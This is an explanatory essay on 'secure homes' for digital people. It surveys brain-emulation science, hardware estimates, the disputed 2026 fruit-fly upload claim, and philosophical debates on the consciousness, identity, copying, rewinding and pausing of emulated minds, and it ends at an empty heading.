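# Secure homes for digital people: protecting emulated minds from the computers that run them

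## What digital people are and how close the technology is

A digital person is a human mind, or a mind much like a human one, that runs as software. Some might begin as copies of particular brains, while others might be created digitally and never have had a biological body. Either kind would think, remember and talk, with a computer performing the functions of neurons. Nobody has made one. Neuroscientists and philosophers who write about the idea also use the terms "mind uploading" and "whole brain emulation", which emphasize copying an existing brain.

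A digital person would depend on a computer more completely than anyone now depends on a house or a hospital. The operator of the hardware, called the host, could copy, alter or delete them unless prevented. A secure home is a virtual environment, surrounded by protective software, that guards against this by controlling what reaches the digital person and what leaves.

Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded the charity evaluator GiveWell, explained the idea for general readers in two 2021 essays. In Cold Takes' *Digital People FAQ*, he asks the reader to imagine a computer simulation of a specific person in a virtual setting, reacting to virtual hunger, weather or an inbox just as the original would. He compares this to a late-1990s video game in which a character based on the American football player Jerry Rice ran and caught roughly as Rice did. Later games imitated him more closely. Karnofsky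 argues that if designers kept improving the character until it gave interviews, joked with its virtual children and filed its virtual taxes exactly as Rice would, the software would have a mind that works like Rice's. It could then hold a job by email and video call, or control a robot.

Most of the consequences of digital people follow from properties they would share with other software. Anyone with access to the files could copy a digital person, so a population could grow as fast as people could build computers. A digital person could run faster or slower than a biological one, and might send a fast temporary copy to finish a task and then let it retire at a slow speed that costs less to run. Programmers would also determine a digital person's surroundings. Digital people would never have to be hungry or ill if they controlled their own environment, but if someone else controlled it,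 they could not escape what that person chose to do. Karnofsky's example of a bad rule is "Whoever owns the server can run whatever they want on it." He believes that sufficiently detailed copies would be conscious, which is a disputed philosophical claim.

### Emulation and simulation

The Jerry Rice analogy is limited because it describes a character whose behaviour grows ever closer to the real man's, and behaviour alone does not settle what is going on inside. *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025) addresses this by distinguishing simulation from emulation, two terms that people often use interchangeably. A simulation matches a system's outputs, given the same inputs and starting conditions, by any means. An emulation matches them by reproducing the system's internal causal workings at a chosen level of detail, so that it behaves like the original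 for the same reasons.

Their example is a language model trained on somebody's diary. The model learns the statistical patterns of the text and may imitate the writer's style and opinions very well. But a diary holds far less information than the writer's brain, and many different brains could have written the same pages. If asked about a childhood memory that the diary never mentions, the model will most likely make up something plausible, whereas an emulation would retrieve the memory or report that there was none.

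HHMI Janelia's *Artificial intelligence brings a virtual fly to life* describes a second example, this time of an animal: an anatomically accurate virtual fruit fly that walks, flies and steers by sight. Researchers trained an artificial neural network to control its body by mimicking the recorded movements of real flies. By the definitions above, this is a good simulation, because the network copies the fly's movements but not its neural circuits.

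How much detail an emulation needs depends on its purpose. A Commodore 64 emulator can run the 1980s home computer's original software by reproducing its instruction set and timing, without modelling every transistor. Nobody knows how much detail would be enough for a brain. Zanichelli and colleagues list features that an emulation might need to include, from wiring and electrical activity down to hormones, glial cells (the brain's non-neuronal cells) and the diffusion of signalling molecules. Under their definition, a model can qualify as an emulation because of how it is built, even if it reproduces the brain poorly.

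### A mind as a sequence of states

Whatever the level of detail, a computer would run a digital person in small steps, and one line describes each step:

(S[t+1], output[t]) = C(S[t], input[t])

S[t] is the complete state at step t, consisting of the strength of every synapse (a junction between neurons) and every voltage and chemical level that the model tracks. input[t] is whatever arrives from outside at that step, such as light on a virtual retina. C is the program that computes the next state and an output, such as a signal to a virtual hand. It includes the rules by which experience changes synapses. If each step covers a tenth of a millisecond, a day of life takes 864 million steps.

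Nothing passes from one step to the next except S, so a stored copy of S[t] is a snapshot of the whole person at that moment, including their memories. Suppose a host stores S[0] at the start of an hour's conversation, and the person has reached S[36,000,000] by the end. If the host then loads S[0] and starts again, it has rewound the person. They don't remember the hour and cannot notice the gap by introspection, because all their memories are in the restored state. If the host instead loads S[0] on a second machine while the first keeps running, the result is a fork: two people who share a past and diverge as soon as their inputs differ. A single timeline is the guarantee that a person will not be rewound or forked without their consent.

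With identical inputs, the two would not diverge at all, as long as C is deterministic. For that, any random numbers in the model have to count as part of the input or the state, and the machines have to do their arithmetic in the same order, since rounding errors otherwise accumulate differently.

Much of protecting a digital person is controlling who can read S, change it or run C on it. Cryptographers commonly use three tools that are relevant here.

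Encryption scrambles data so that only someone with the right key can read it. Symmetric encryption uses the same key to encrypt and decrypt. In public-key encryption, anyone can encrypt a message with a published key, but only the holder of the matching secret key can decrypt it. Without the key, a host storing an encrypted snapshot effectively has a file of random noise. But ordinary encryption does not protect a running mind, because C has to work on the actual contents of S[t]. Somebody must decrypt the state before each step, and it is readable on the host's machine during that step.

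A digital signature shows that the holder of a secret key approved a specific message. The signer uses the key to compute a short string from the message, and anyone can check that string with the matching public key. Changing a single character of the message makes the check fail. A home could use signatures to tell a genuine letter from a forged one, or an authorised software update from a malicious one. A signature does not prove that a message is recent, so a snapshot signed last year still passes the check today.

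A hash function turns data of any length into a short fingerprint, which is 32 bytes long for the widely used SHA-256. The same data always give the same fingerprint, and nobody knows a practical way to find two different inputs that share one. A friend outside could keep the hash of a digital person's state and later check whether an enormous file contains the same state, without having stored a copy. Hashing can also make a diary tamper-evident. Each entry includes the hash of the one before, so changing an old entry would require changing every later one.

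### What neuroscience can do so far

To build an emulation, researchers need a map of the brain's wiring, recordings of its activity and a model that joins the two. The wiring map, or connectome, comes from dead tissue, and making it destroys the brain. Technicians fix the brain chemically, cut it into slices tens of nanometres thick and image each slice, usually with an electron microscope. Software then traces the neurons from slice to slice, and people correct its mistakes. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that the cost per neuron has fallen from about $16,500 for the first worm connectome to roughly $100 in recent work on zebrafish larvae. They also estimate that fewer than 500 people worldwide work directly on brain emulation. The table shows the state of the field as they described it in September 2025.

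| Animal | Wiring map | Recorded activity | Models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Roundworm (*C. elegans*, about 300 neurons) | About ten datasets from separate animals | About half of the neurons at once | Crawling and simple sensing in a simulated body |
| Fruit fly | Complete maps of a female brain and a male central nervous system | Tens of thousands of neurons | Whole-brain models that predict responses in feeding and grooming circuits |
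| Zebrafish larva | Whole brain imaged several times, correction unfinished | About 80% of the brain | Mostly single circuits, such as one that controls eye position |
| Mouse | One cubic millimetre of visual cortex, about 120,000 neurons | Up to a million neurons, about 1% of the brain | Pieces of cortex with partly inferred wiring |
| Human | About one cubic millimetre of cortex, with 104 neurons fully corrected | Small samples from patients | Brain-sized networks of simplified neurons, as feasibility tests |

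Biologists have had the wiring diagram of the worm C. elegans since 1986 but still cannot emulate the animal. OpenWorm, a volunteer project that began in 2011, models everything from ion channels to muscles and gets a virtual worm to crawl, but in the version that Zanichelli and colleagues describe, signals run only from the neurons to the body. A newer model, BAAIWorm, also sends signals from the body back to the neurons and reproduces the worm's zigzag path, but its synapses do not change with experience. Other researchers did not model the biology and instead trained neural networks on recordings from 284 worms. These networks can predict neural activity about 20 seconds ahead.

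A wiring map does not show all the ways neurons affect one another. One team stimulated neurons in the worm's head with light, measured how the signal spread across 23,433 pairs of neurons, and found that it often took routes the anatomy did not predict. Neurons also release chemicals, including peptides, that act at a distance from any synapse. Biologists have matched 461 pairs of these peptides and their receptors in the worm alone. This slower chemical signaling, called neuromodulation, is still largely absent from brain models.

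Plasticity, the way experience changes a brain, may be harder still. Synapses strengthen or weaken over milliseconds, hours and longer periods, and the brain grows new connections and drops old ones over days and weeks. The quick changes are fairly well understood. To study the slow ones, scientists would want to watch individual synapses in a working brain for days, but the methods that show such fine detail kill the tissue, so they capture only a single moment. A model without slow plasticity might respond sensibly for some seconds or minutes, but it could not form a lasting memory, and a person in that condition could hardly lead a life. Slightly wrong rules for plasticity might be worse in some ways than none, since drugs and hormones that disturb learning also disturb mood and personality.

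The remaining gap is in recordings of neural activity. According to Zanichelli and colleagues, nobody has recorded more than 90% of an animal's neurons at once at the level of single cells. Calcium imaging, the method with the widest coverage, usually takes between one and 30 readings a second and misses many individual nerve impulses, and sessions last only minutes or hours. In mammals the obstacles are partly physical and will probably remain. Zanichelli and colleagues therefore recommend working out how function follows from structure in worms, fish and flies, then applying those rules to larger brains for which only a wiring map is obtainable, though it is an open question whether the rules carry over from a fly to a human. They also found no published model of any animal that scored highly on all ten measures of realism.

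Ruohan Zhang of the University of Warwick and colleagues came to a similar view from medicine, according to The Brighter Side of News' *Creating a digital copy of the human brain faces a bigger problem*. Their review concerns "digital twin brains", models of individual patients that doctors would update with new measurements. They stress the difficulty of measuring a living brain in enough detail more than the number of neurons a computer can handle. They expect twins to combine detailed microscopy of a few small regions with statistical maps of cell types and MRI scans of the patient. That might be enough to help choose a treatment, but most of the wiring would be based on averages, which presumably leave out a person's own memories.

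### The fruit fly of March 2026

In early March 2026 a start-up, Eon Systems, released a video of a virtual fly walking, cleaning itself and feeding, beside an image of a brain. Its chief executive, Michael Andregg, wrote on X, "We've uploaded a fruit fly." Millions of people saw the posts. According to The Decoder's *Startup claims first full brain emulation of a fruit fly*, the emulation covered more than 125,000 neurons and 50 million synapses, and controlled a body in MuJoCo, a physics simulator.

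The brain model came from earlier academic work by Philip Shiu, who also co-wrote the 2025 report on brain emulation, and his colleagues. It is about as simple as such a model can be: each neuron adds up its inputs, leaks some of the charge and fires when the total passes a threshold. Mineault (2026), in *Are flies playing Beat Saber?*, explains that every neuron has the same parameters. The strength of each connection is the number of synapses in the map, positive or negative, times a single constant that the modellers found by trial and error. The fact that such a crude model can predict anything about feeding is a real scientific result, and it suggests that wiring determines much of what a fly's brain does.

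The dispute was over how much of the behaviour in the video came from that model. Carboncopies Foundation's *No, a Fruit Fly has not been uploaded* points out that the body software already contained the routines for walking and grooming, and that the brain model only switched them on and off. With a body like that, even the output of a random number generator could be made to look like normal fly behaviour. The glowing neurons in the video belonged to a separate model, an artificial visual system that was trained on tasks and did not represent any individual fly. The foundation would judge an emulation by whether its neurons fire in the same patterns and rhythms as a living fly's, and an upload by whether it carries the memories or synaptic strengths of an individual. Carboncopies exists to promote brain emulation, and it credits Eon with a clever integration of existing work.

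Andregg, the company's chief executive, claimed a behavioural accuracy of 91 per cent and said he thought the fly was conscious in a limited way. Other specialists were not persuaded either. Phonandroid's *Le cerveau d'une mouche a-t-il vraiment été transféré dans un ordinateur ?* (2026) reports that Shahab Bakhtiari, a neuroscientist at the University of Montreal, thought the company's blog post was not enough to validate its claims, and Alexander Bates of Harvard had expected a full account of the method. The company's technical post, Eon Systems' *How the Eon Team Produced a Virtual Embodied Fly* (2026), is more modest than Andregg's claims and describes the fly as "very much a work-in-progress" and a first step.

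HHMI Janelia has since released a connectome of a male fly that includes the ventral nerve cord, the counterpart of a spinal cord, which lets modellers connect a brain to a body along the fly's own wiring. Enthusiasts soon had virtual flies playing video games. Mineault examined the demonstrations and found that most of those with available source code did not run the full loop from sensation to movement. The best-known one was trained on a single music track and failed on others, according to its developer. Mineault concluded in September 2026 that no one had uploaded a fly.

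Relatives or officials who met the talking avatar of a human emulation would face the same puzzle as the viewers of the fly video, because the software around a failed emulation could hide its faults and make the avatar charming.

### Computing power and memory

Suppose that neuroscientists had all the data. A rough calculation shows what one human emulation would then demand. A human brain has about 86 billion neurons and 170 trillion synapses. Let the model divide each neuron into five electrical compartments, allow each synapse short-term changes in strength, and advance in steps of a tenth of a millisecond. A neuron then costs about 3.45 million arithmetic operations per second (FLOP/s) and a synapse about 80,000:

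(8.6 × 10^10 × 3.45 × 10^6) + (1.7 × 10^14 × 8 × 10^4) ≈ 1.4 × 10^19 FLOP/s

Synapses account for 98% of the total. Nvidia's H100, a common data-centre chip, performs about 6.7 × 10^13 operations per second on this kind of irregular work, so a real-time emulation would need around 209,000 H100s. That figure excludes long-term plasticity, which might double it.

Much less computation may be enough. Neurons in the cortex fire only a few times a second, so a given synapse is inactive at nearly every step. A program that updates a synapse only when a signal arrives could cut the total work by a factor of 10 to 50, and storing numbers less precisely would double the speed of each chip. The requirement would then fall to between 3 × 10^17 and 10^18 FLOP/s, even with plasticity included. Nobody has demonstrated these gains on a network of this size, and the largest unknown is the overhead of passing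 signals among so many chips.

Memory then becomes the constraint. The state S, including the extra variables needed for plasticity, takes up about 3 to 5 petabytes (a petabyte is a million gigabytes), and an H100 holds 80 gigabytes. Estimates based on memory range from 10,000 to 40,000 H100-equivalent chips for one person. Only the top of that range can hold roughly the full state, since 10,000 chips hold 0.8 petabytes. The lower estimates assume that programmers can delete the weakest half or more of the synapses without harm, which no one has tested in a detailed brain model. At $2 per chip-hour, the chips would cost $20,000 to $80,000 for each hour of life.

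The chips must exchange signals before every step, which probably limits an emulation of this design to about five times human speed. The largest simulation so far, in 2024, ran 86 billion simplified neurons on 14,000 chips at about 1/120 of real time.

All of these figures depend on the model's level of detail. A coarser model might need far less hardware, and one that tracked individual molecules might need far more. At the current figures, a digital person's state would be spread over thousands of machines and the cables between them, and a secure home would have to protect all of it.

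### When it might happen

Karnofsky wrote in 2021 that digital people "certainly aren't possible today" and that neuroscience did not seem anywhere near ready. He still thought they might arrive within decades, because advanced AI could speed up research of every kind. He thought observing the brain was the hard part and guessed that existing hardware might already be able to run the result. The estimates above are less encouraging about the computing power needed, though they do not rule out running one emulation in the largest data centres.

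A stronger version of his view holds that emulation will almost certainly come after AI that matches human researchers, because emulation requires so much physical work. One plan for scanning a human brain in a year would cut it into 1.2 million blocks, expand each block in a gel and image them all on about 16,000 microscopes of a type that nobody yet makes in such numbers. Before that, researchers would need to learn the rules of plasticity, perhaps from millions of experiments on cultured neurons that take one to three months to mature, and then test the whole procedure on mice. Very capable AI could design the experiments and trace the neurons, but it could not make the cells grow much faster. By this estimate, the work would take about six months after such AI arrives if everything went right the first time, and more likely over a year.

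The argument depends on uncertain assumptions. One is that funding for emulation will stay small; spending on the scale that AI now attracts would bring the date forward. Another is that AI will reach human level within about 20 years. The estimate of a year or more also depends on the assumption that no undiscovered feature of the brain is essential, but researchers cannot yet say which features matter even in a worm.

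Some people may have their brains preserved before emulation is possible. Nectome, an American company, is developing a method that fixes a brain chemically and then keeps it cold, in the hope that later technology can read it. *¿Es posible transferir la mente humana a una computadora para siempre?*, published by Ámbito, notes that the procedure preserves the brain's structure but cannot restore its activity. If anyone ever revives such a brain as software, that person will have agreed to be preserved without knowing who would host them.

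If emulation follows quickly on advanced AI, there may be little time between the first convincing emulation of a mouse and the first emulation of a human, so protections for digital people would have to exist beforehand. The first hosts would probably be the few companies and governments with large enough computers, because each person would need tens of thousands of chips.

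## Whether digital people would matter morally and what they would be owed

A host's obligations to the software on its chips depend mainly on whether that software is conscious, meaning that there is something it is like to be that software. A conscious being can suffer or enjoy its life, so its interests matter for its own sake. Philosophers call this moral status. It is separate from legal personhood, which legislatures and courts decide. The philosopher David Chalmers (2014), in *Mind Uploading*, notes that no one has a "consciousness meter" that could settle the question for any system, biological or artificial. A complete physical description of a mouse might explain everything it does without revealing what being a mouse is like, or whether it is like anything at all.

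### The case for conscious emulations

Functionalists hold that consciousness depends on how the parts of a system affect one another, whatever they are made of, while biological theorists hold that only living things can be conscious. Chalmers leans towards functionalism. He says no one can explain how either a silicon chip or a mass of neurons could be conscious. Since nobody has found a difference between the two that would matter, he thinks the default should be that both can be conscious.

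His main argument is a thought experiment in which surgeons replace a patient's neurons one at a time with artificial parts that respond to every input exactly as the originals would.

1. After one replacement, the neighbouring neurons receive the same signals as before, so the rest of the brain carries on unchanged. If the patient said she was conscious before the operation, she says so afterwards.
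2. The surgeons continue until no biological neurons remain, and her behaviour never changes. Her consciousness must have vanished suddenly, faded over many replacements or lasted throughout.
3. Suppose it vanished suddenly. The surgeons could have carried out the crucial replacement in ten smaller stages, and each of those in ten more. Either the loss turns out to be gradual after all, or one component smaller than a neuron made the difference between a full mental life and none, which seems extremely unlikely.
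4. Suppose it faded. At some stage she might see only in black and white while describing colours as fluently as ever and believing that nothing had changed. She would be conscious, clear-headed and completely wrong about her own experience.
5. The most plausible remaining possibility is that she stayed conscious throughout, so the wholly artificial system at the end is conscious too.

Chalmers concludes that consciousness is an "organizational invariant", a property that any two systems share if they have the same pattern of causes and effects. He thinks consciousness is in this respect like computing, which a simulated computer really does, rather than like wetness, which a simulated rainstorm does not produce.

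The argument is weak at step 4. The patient's failure to notice any change is not evidence that nothing has changed, because the surgeons chose parts that guarantee she will give the same reports whatever happens to her experience. Eric Schwitzgebel and David Udell made a similar criticism of the philosopher Susan Schneider's "chip test", in which people would swap in artificial neurons and check whether their consciousness had dimmed. Schwitzgebel extends the criticism to the gradual-replacement argument in a passage reproduced on downes.ca. The argument is left with the intuition that a healthy mind could not be so mistaken about itself, which many people share but which is weaker than a proof.

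The argument also covers only perfect replacements, not cruder models such as the fruit fly model or a human emulation without slow plasticity. Those systems might be conscious, but the case for that would have to rest on a different argument.

In *Propositions Concerning Digital Minds and Society*, Bostrom and Shulman (2023) very tentatively take the functionalist side, proposing that any material running the right computations could support consciousness, that sufficiently accurate human emulations would be conscious, and that some AI systems built quite unlike brains could be too. They expect the truth to be close to theories such as global workspace theory. On that theory, information becomes conscious when the brain broadcasts it to many specialised processes at once, and a faithful emulation would reproduce this broadcasting.

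Bostrom and Shulman also propose two principles against discrimination. If two beings have the same functions and the same conscious experience, they have the same moral status, whatever material they run on and however they came into existence. The principle about origins matters for digital people whom programmers create from scratch. Bostrom and Shulman accept that beings with equal status may still need different rules, for example about reproduction if some can copy themselves in seconds.

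### Why an emulation might not be conscious

The best-known objection is John Searle's Chinese room, from 1980. A man who knows no Chinese sits in a room with a rulebook for matching Chinese characters to other Chinese characters. By following it, he writes answers that people outside mistake for a native speaker's, but he understands none of them. A computer also only manipulates symbols by rule, so Searle concluded that running a program can never be enough for understanding. He applied this even to a program that simulates every neuron in a Chinese speaker's head. He thought brains produce minds through their particular biological powers, so simulating a brain would no more produce a mind than simulating a stomach would digest food.

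The usual reply is that the man is only a component, and that any understanding belongs to the whole system of man, rulebook and notes. Searle answered that the man could memorise the rulebook and still not understand. That answer relies on picturing a man with a large book, which is misleading about the scale. Each step of a human emulation covers a tenth of a millisecond and takes roughly 1.4 × 10^15 operations, so a man doing one operation a second would need about 44 million years to complete one step. Intuitions about what such a process could or could not understand are weak evidence either way.

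The neuroscientist Giulio Tononi's integrated information theory leads to a different objection. On this theory, consciousness is a property of a system's physical cause and effect, whatever program the system runs. Its amount, written Φ, is how much more the whole system constrains its own past and future than its parts do separately. In an ordinary processor each transistor interacts with only a few others, so Φ stays tiny even while the processor simulates a brain exactly. A perfect emulation in a data centre would therefore have almost no experience, but the same mind might have a great deal on neuromorphic hardware, whose physical circuits copy the connections between neurons. A supporter of the theory could accept Chalmers's conclusion for a patient with a separate chip in place of each neuron, but reject it if a conventional computer did the chips' work.

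This objection is harder to dismiss than Searle's because it doesn't depend on anything special about carbon. But it also separates consciousness from everything a mind does, which is why Bostrom and Shulman reject integrated information theory. They think a good theory should help explain why people believe they are conscious and talk about it, whereas under this one a system could have all the psychological functions of consciousness without being conscious, or have none of those functions and any amount of consciousness. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson pointed out in 2014 that a large, simple grid of logic gates could have a higher Φ than a human brain while doing nothing anyone would call thinking, and Tononi accepted this consequence of the theory.

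Anil Seth, a neuroscientist at the University of Sussex, defends biological naturalism, the view that consciousness depends on being alive. He argues that brains do not divide into software and hardware as computers do, because what a neuron does cannot be separated from its chemistry and its need for energy. The brain's most basic task is to keep the body alive by regulating things like heartbeat and temperature, and Seth traces emotion and the sense of self to that regulation. A program has no comparable need to keep itself going, since its state S stays undamaged on a disk if the host halts it, whereas a halted body decays. Seth also doubts that anyone could make the perfect replacement parts that the gradual-replacement argument requires, because a part that was not alive might never do everything a neuron does. Chomanski (2022), in *Sims and Vulnerability*, reports a related suggestion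 by the philosopher Eric Mandelbaum that consciousness could arise from the constant translation between electrical and chemical signals in the brain's hardware. If so, a copy would have to reproduce the brain in finer detail than whole neurons.

A functionalist can add metabolism to the model and give the emulation a virtual body to keep alive, but Seth would regard that as more simulation. The dispute therefore depends on whether a non-living part could have all of a neuron's effects on its neighbours, which neuroscientists cannot yet say. If it could, a patient whose neurons had been replaced with such parts would go on describing her feelings exactly as before, and biological naturalists would have to say that she was mistaken about having any. Otherwise, the thought experiment rests on a false premise.

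### Acting without knowing

A working emulation would not settle whether emulations are conscious, because a faithful copy of someone who believes she is conscious would say that she is, whichever theory of consciousness is true. Hosts and governments would still have to decide how to treat her.

Animals will probably be emulated before people, and *Ethics of brain emulations* (Sandberg, 2014) offers a rule for treating emulated animals, the principle of analogy. As the bioethics site BioEdge quotes Anders Sandberg, people should assume that an emulated system could have the same mental properties as the original and treat it accordingly. Live Science's *Uploading the Mind* gives his example: if pinching a living mouse's tail is cruel, so is pinching the simulated tail of an emulated mouse. *How much should we care for virtual mice?* (Sandberg, 2015) defends the rule as a precaution, because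 nobody can know whether the virtual animal suffers. According to Gizmodo, Sandberg also told an audience that making simulations accurate enough to replace laboratory animals would probably require experiments on laboratory animals.

Extending the principle to humans means that an emulated adult should receive the protections of a biological adult, including a right to refuse. The principle is useful because a host can apply it without first choosing a theory of consciousness, but it gives less guidance where there is no clear original. Bradley and Saad (2025), in *AI Alignment Versus AI Ethical Treatment*, imagine Emma, an emulation that a company assembles from averaged scans of thousands of volunteers. Her early versions barely function. Later ones are in something like a dream or a psychosis, and she becomes coherent only after the equivalent of millions of years of trial and error.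 The closest biological comparison for the early versions may be a patient with severe brain damage, whom doctors would still try to keep out of pain.

People could err by denying moral status to emulations that are conscious or by granting it to emulations that are not. If emulations are conscious and hosts treat them as files, the harm could exceed any in history, because emulations are easy to copy. Suppose an official thinks there is a one in ten chance that an emulation is conscious, and a company plans to run a million copies of it in distress. The expected number of victims is 100,000, but either all the copies are conscious or none are, so there is a 90% chance that nobody suffers and a 10% chance that a million people do. Chomanski notes that such worries have led the philosopher Thomas Metzinger to call for a complete ban on research into artificial consciousness, while John Basl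 prefers milder precautions.

Protecting software that feels nothing would also have drawbacks. The money spent on computing might have helped biological people instead. Scientists who could not experiment on emulated mice might return to living ones, whose suffering is much less doubtful. In the worst case, people would come to trust the technology, give up their biological lives to be uploaded, and leave behind programs with no conscious experience.

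Storing an emulation's state is a useful precaution whether or not emulations matter morally. A host that is unsure can stop the emulation and save its state, which should cost far less than running it, and put off deciding whether deletion would be killing. Bostrom and Shulman similarly suggest storing the states of early AI systems so that people could compensate them later.

### Surviving and mattering

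A person considering an upload would want to know both whether the result will be conscious and whether it will be them. Chalmers points out that these questions can have different answers. A twin who matched you molecule for molecule would have the same kinds of experience as you, but if someone killed you and spared the twin, you would still be dead. So the same organisation may be enough for consciousness but not for identity.

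Chalmers illustrates the worry that destructive uploading is death with a man called Dave. A scanner makes a digital copy, DigiDave, and leaves the biological man, BioDave, unharmed. BioDave naturally thinks that he is Dave and that DigiDave is a copy. But if Dave does not survive as DigiDave in that case, it is hard to see how he would do so if BioDave were destroyed. Those who tie identity to a living brain or organism accept this and regard destructive uploading as death. Those who tie it to continuity of memory and character generally think that Dave survives. On a third view, he survives as whichever successor is most closely related to him, so his survival depends on what happens to somebody else. Chalmers leans towards optimism about survival, but he would still hesitate before being uploaded.

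Wiley and Koene (2016) argue in *The Fallacy of Favoring Gradual Replacement Mind Uploading Over Scan-and-Copy* that gradually replacing a brain's neurons is no safer than scanning a preserved brain, though many people feel that it is. They imagine a replacement that takes years, then speed it up until every neuron switches at the same instant. They compare that with building an identical artificial brain from a scan, first close to the old brain and then further away. They find no speed or distance at which survival could reasonably turn into death, and conclude that either both procedures preserve identity or neither does. Weber, in *Selective Optimism about Mind-Uploading*, replies that a person can rationally expect to survive the gradual procedure but not the scan.

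People who work on preserving human bodies and brains for future revival disagree about whether an emulation of the best possible quality would be a genuine revival. McKenzie, Cerullo and colleagues (2025), in *Practitioner forecasts of technological progress in biostasis*, invited 46 of them to take a survey, and 22 replied. Thirteen mostly or fully expected that it would be (the survey combined the two answers), and three leaned that way, for a total of 73%. Five (23%) at least leaned against, and one was unsure. The sample is very small, and the organisers recruited it from a biostasis conference and their own networks, so it probably overstates optimism. McKenzie and colleagues also cite a larger survey that asked philosophers about a teleporter that destroys the traveller and builds a duplicate; 40.1% called it death and 35.2% survival. One biostasis respondent remarked that a faithful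 emulation of an enthusiast would be enthusiastic about having survived, so the digital person's own testimony would not help settle the question.

Doubts about identity don't affect what a host owes to the person who is now running. Someone who believes that Dave died in the scanner still faces a being who has Dave's memories and, if functionalists are right, can suffer. Newborn babies are not continuations of anyone, and people owe them protection. These doubts do weaken Dave's power to sign contracts on the upload's behalf before the scan. If he agreed that his host could rewind or copy the upload, and the upload is somebody else, he tried to give away another person's rights.

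### Deleting a copy

In *The Ghost in the Quantum Turing Machine*, Aaronson (2013) imagines a mountaineer who makes backups of herself before a dangerous climb and comes home unharmed. The backups are now an expensive nuisance. He asks whether destroying them would be murder, suicide or neither.

If the backups have never run, deleting them ends no experience, and they contain only what the mountaineer remembers or has outgrown. She loses only her insurance. Deleting one of two running copies with identical inputs is a harder case, because it stops something under way, but no memory, plan or friendship disappears. Once their inputs differ, each copy acquires thoughts that the other lacks. After a year apart, they might have different jobs and different people who would miss them.

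Aaronson opposes any irreversible destruction of knowledge, thoughts or perspectives, except possibly by their owner. He considers the destruction worse the more valuable the thing is, the longer it took to create and the harder it is to replace. Under this rule, deleting the last copy of an emulated person would be murder, while deleting a copy that can be restored from a backup would at worst be like damaging property. The rule explains why divergence between copies matters, and it can be applied without knowing whether emulations are conscious.

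Aaronson's account of why murder is wrong is incomplete because it considers only what the rest of society loses. If a host tortured a digital person for a day and then restored the previous day's snapshot, it would have destroyed little that society values, but it would have done something terrible on any view that allows emulations to suffer. Bradley and Saad take the common-sense position that destroying a person usually wrongs that person, and they count the many discarded versions of Emma as separate victims. McKenzie and colleagues describe two camps among supporters of emulation. One holds that every branch is immediately a distinct person, whose termination is death. The other holds that identity consists mainly in memories, so deleting a branch may be permissible if its memories survive elsewhere.

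Both camps would object to deleting a long-running fork whose memories nobody has kept. They would disagree about deleting a fork that is a few seconds old, and in that case a cautious host would ask the fork.

### Whether identical lives count twice

Engineers often run the same calculation on two machines to catch errors. If they did this with a digital person who had a toothache, would there be twice as much pain?

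Nick Bostrom argued in *Quantity of Experience* (2006) that running the same mind twice would produce more experience than running it once. If the universe is large enough, every possible human experience already occurs somewhere. If repeating an experience added nothing, torturing a person would add no suffering to such a universe, and nobody would have a reason to prevent it. In Bostrom and Shulman's restatement, two runs of a program produce "twice as much" experience as one, other things being equal.

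The physicist Adrian Kent (2019), in *Replication Ethics*, is much less sure. He imagines that technicians can scan terminally ill 21-year-olds and give them good emulated lives, sealed off from the world. They can either run Alice's life N times or give one life each to N different people. Every run of Alice's life is identical, and no Alice knows about the others. If we simply add up the value of the lives, both plans are worth N times one life, and repeating Alice is cheaper because she needs only one scan. Yet creating a billion identical Alices seems worse than creating a billion different people.

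Kent separates two versions of this intuition, "replication inferiority", on which repeats are worth less than new lives, and "replication futility", on which they are worth nothing. Functionalism gives the futility view some support. If only the pattern of information processing matters, the number of physical objects carrying it out may not matter. It isn't even clear how to count them, since one could split every wire in a computer lengthwise and describe the result as two computers doing the same thing. Bostrom also considered partial duplication and concluded that the number of experiences need not be a whole number.

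Small differences between copies do not justify the additive view. Kent argues that if one copy of Alice briefly sees a slightly different shade of red, her life can hardly go from worthless repetition to full value. The value of a group of lives would therefore have to depend on how different they are. Under replication futility, two identical lives are worth only as much as one, and their combined value presumably rises towards the sum of their separate values as they become more different. No one has a defensible way to measure this difference, and Kent recognises the danger in trying, because the same measure might give a lower value to biological people whose lives look alike.

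His examples are all good lives, and the intuition changes when the lives are bad. People may be indifferent to a second run of Alice's happiness, but few would be comfortable with a host that ran a minute of agony a million times on the grounds that only one minute counted. Given the uncertainty, it seems safer to count every repetition of suffering in full and to treat repeated happiness as adding nothing. An engineer who wanted to run a duplicate as a safety check would then need a good reason to repeat anything painful.

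### Rewinding and pausing

Rewinding a digital person is partly like giving a patient one of the sedatives that let people talk during a procedure but leave them unable to remember it. Few people think that such a patient has died. Rewinding a digital person by an hour removes more than memories, though, because it undoes everything the hour changed, including any change of mind. People who regard each branch as a separate person would say that the rewind ends one life and starts another from the snapshot. If continuity of memory is what matters, the seriousness depends on how much is lost. Losing an hour is like the sedative, whereas losing thirty years might take away a marriage, a profession and most of the character formed in that time. Aaronson's rule about irreplaceable loss also makes the seriousness a matter of degree. It implies that a host would do something less final if it kept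 the later state, because the later person would then be on hold and the restarted one would be a fork.

The loss of experience is only part of what is wrong. In the story by Bradley and Saad, the company erases Emma's memory whenever she makes a choice it dislikes, adjusts her and tests her again. It also repeatedly resets her to the moment just after she wakes from a nap following a pleasant holiday, because she works best in that state. She can refuse, but her refusal has no effect because the company can restart the conversation. Rewinding a person in this way also prevents them from learning from how others treat them.

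Erasing a digital person's memories could be harmless or even useful if they consent. They might want to lose the memory of an assault, for example. Bostrom and Shulman imagine a digital inspector who examines a private computer, reports whether any crime is taking place and then discards all memory of what was there.

Pausing an emulation destroys none of its stored state, and the person would not feel it. A computer already leaves a gap between one step and the next, and a hundred-year pause is a longer gap. Zimmer (2011), in *Brain Cuttings*, quotes Chalmers as saying that each waking from sleep is "a bit like the commencement of a new person" and that this is good enough for ordinary survival. Bostrom and Shulman compare emulation to recovery from a coma. Some heart operations are a closer comparison than either, because surgeons cool patients until the brain's electrical activity stops,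 and the patients wake with their memories. People who think survival requires an unbroken stream of consciousness have to explain how these patients survive.

A century's pause would still be a grave harm to most people. They would wake to find their friends dead or greatly changed, their skills out of date and their savings owned by strangers. Throughout the pause, the host could also have done anything to them, and they would have had no way to object. If nobody ever restarts them, the pause is as bad as death. Somebody with an incurable fault in their emulation might gladly choose the same pause, as some patients now choose preservation.

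### The interests at stake

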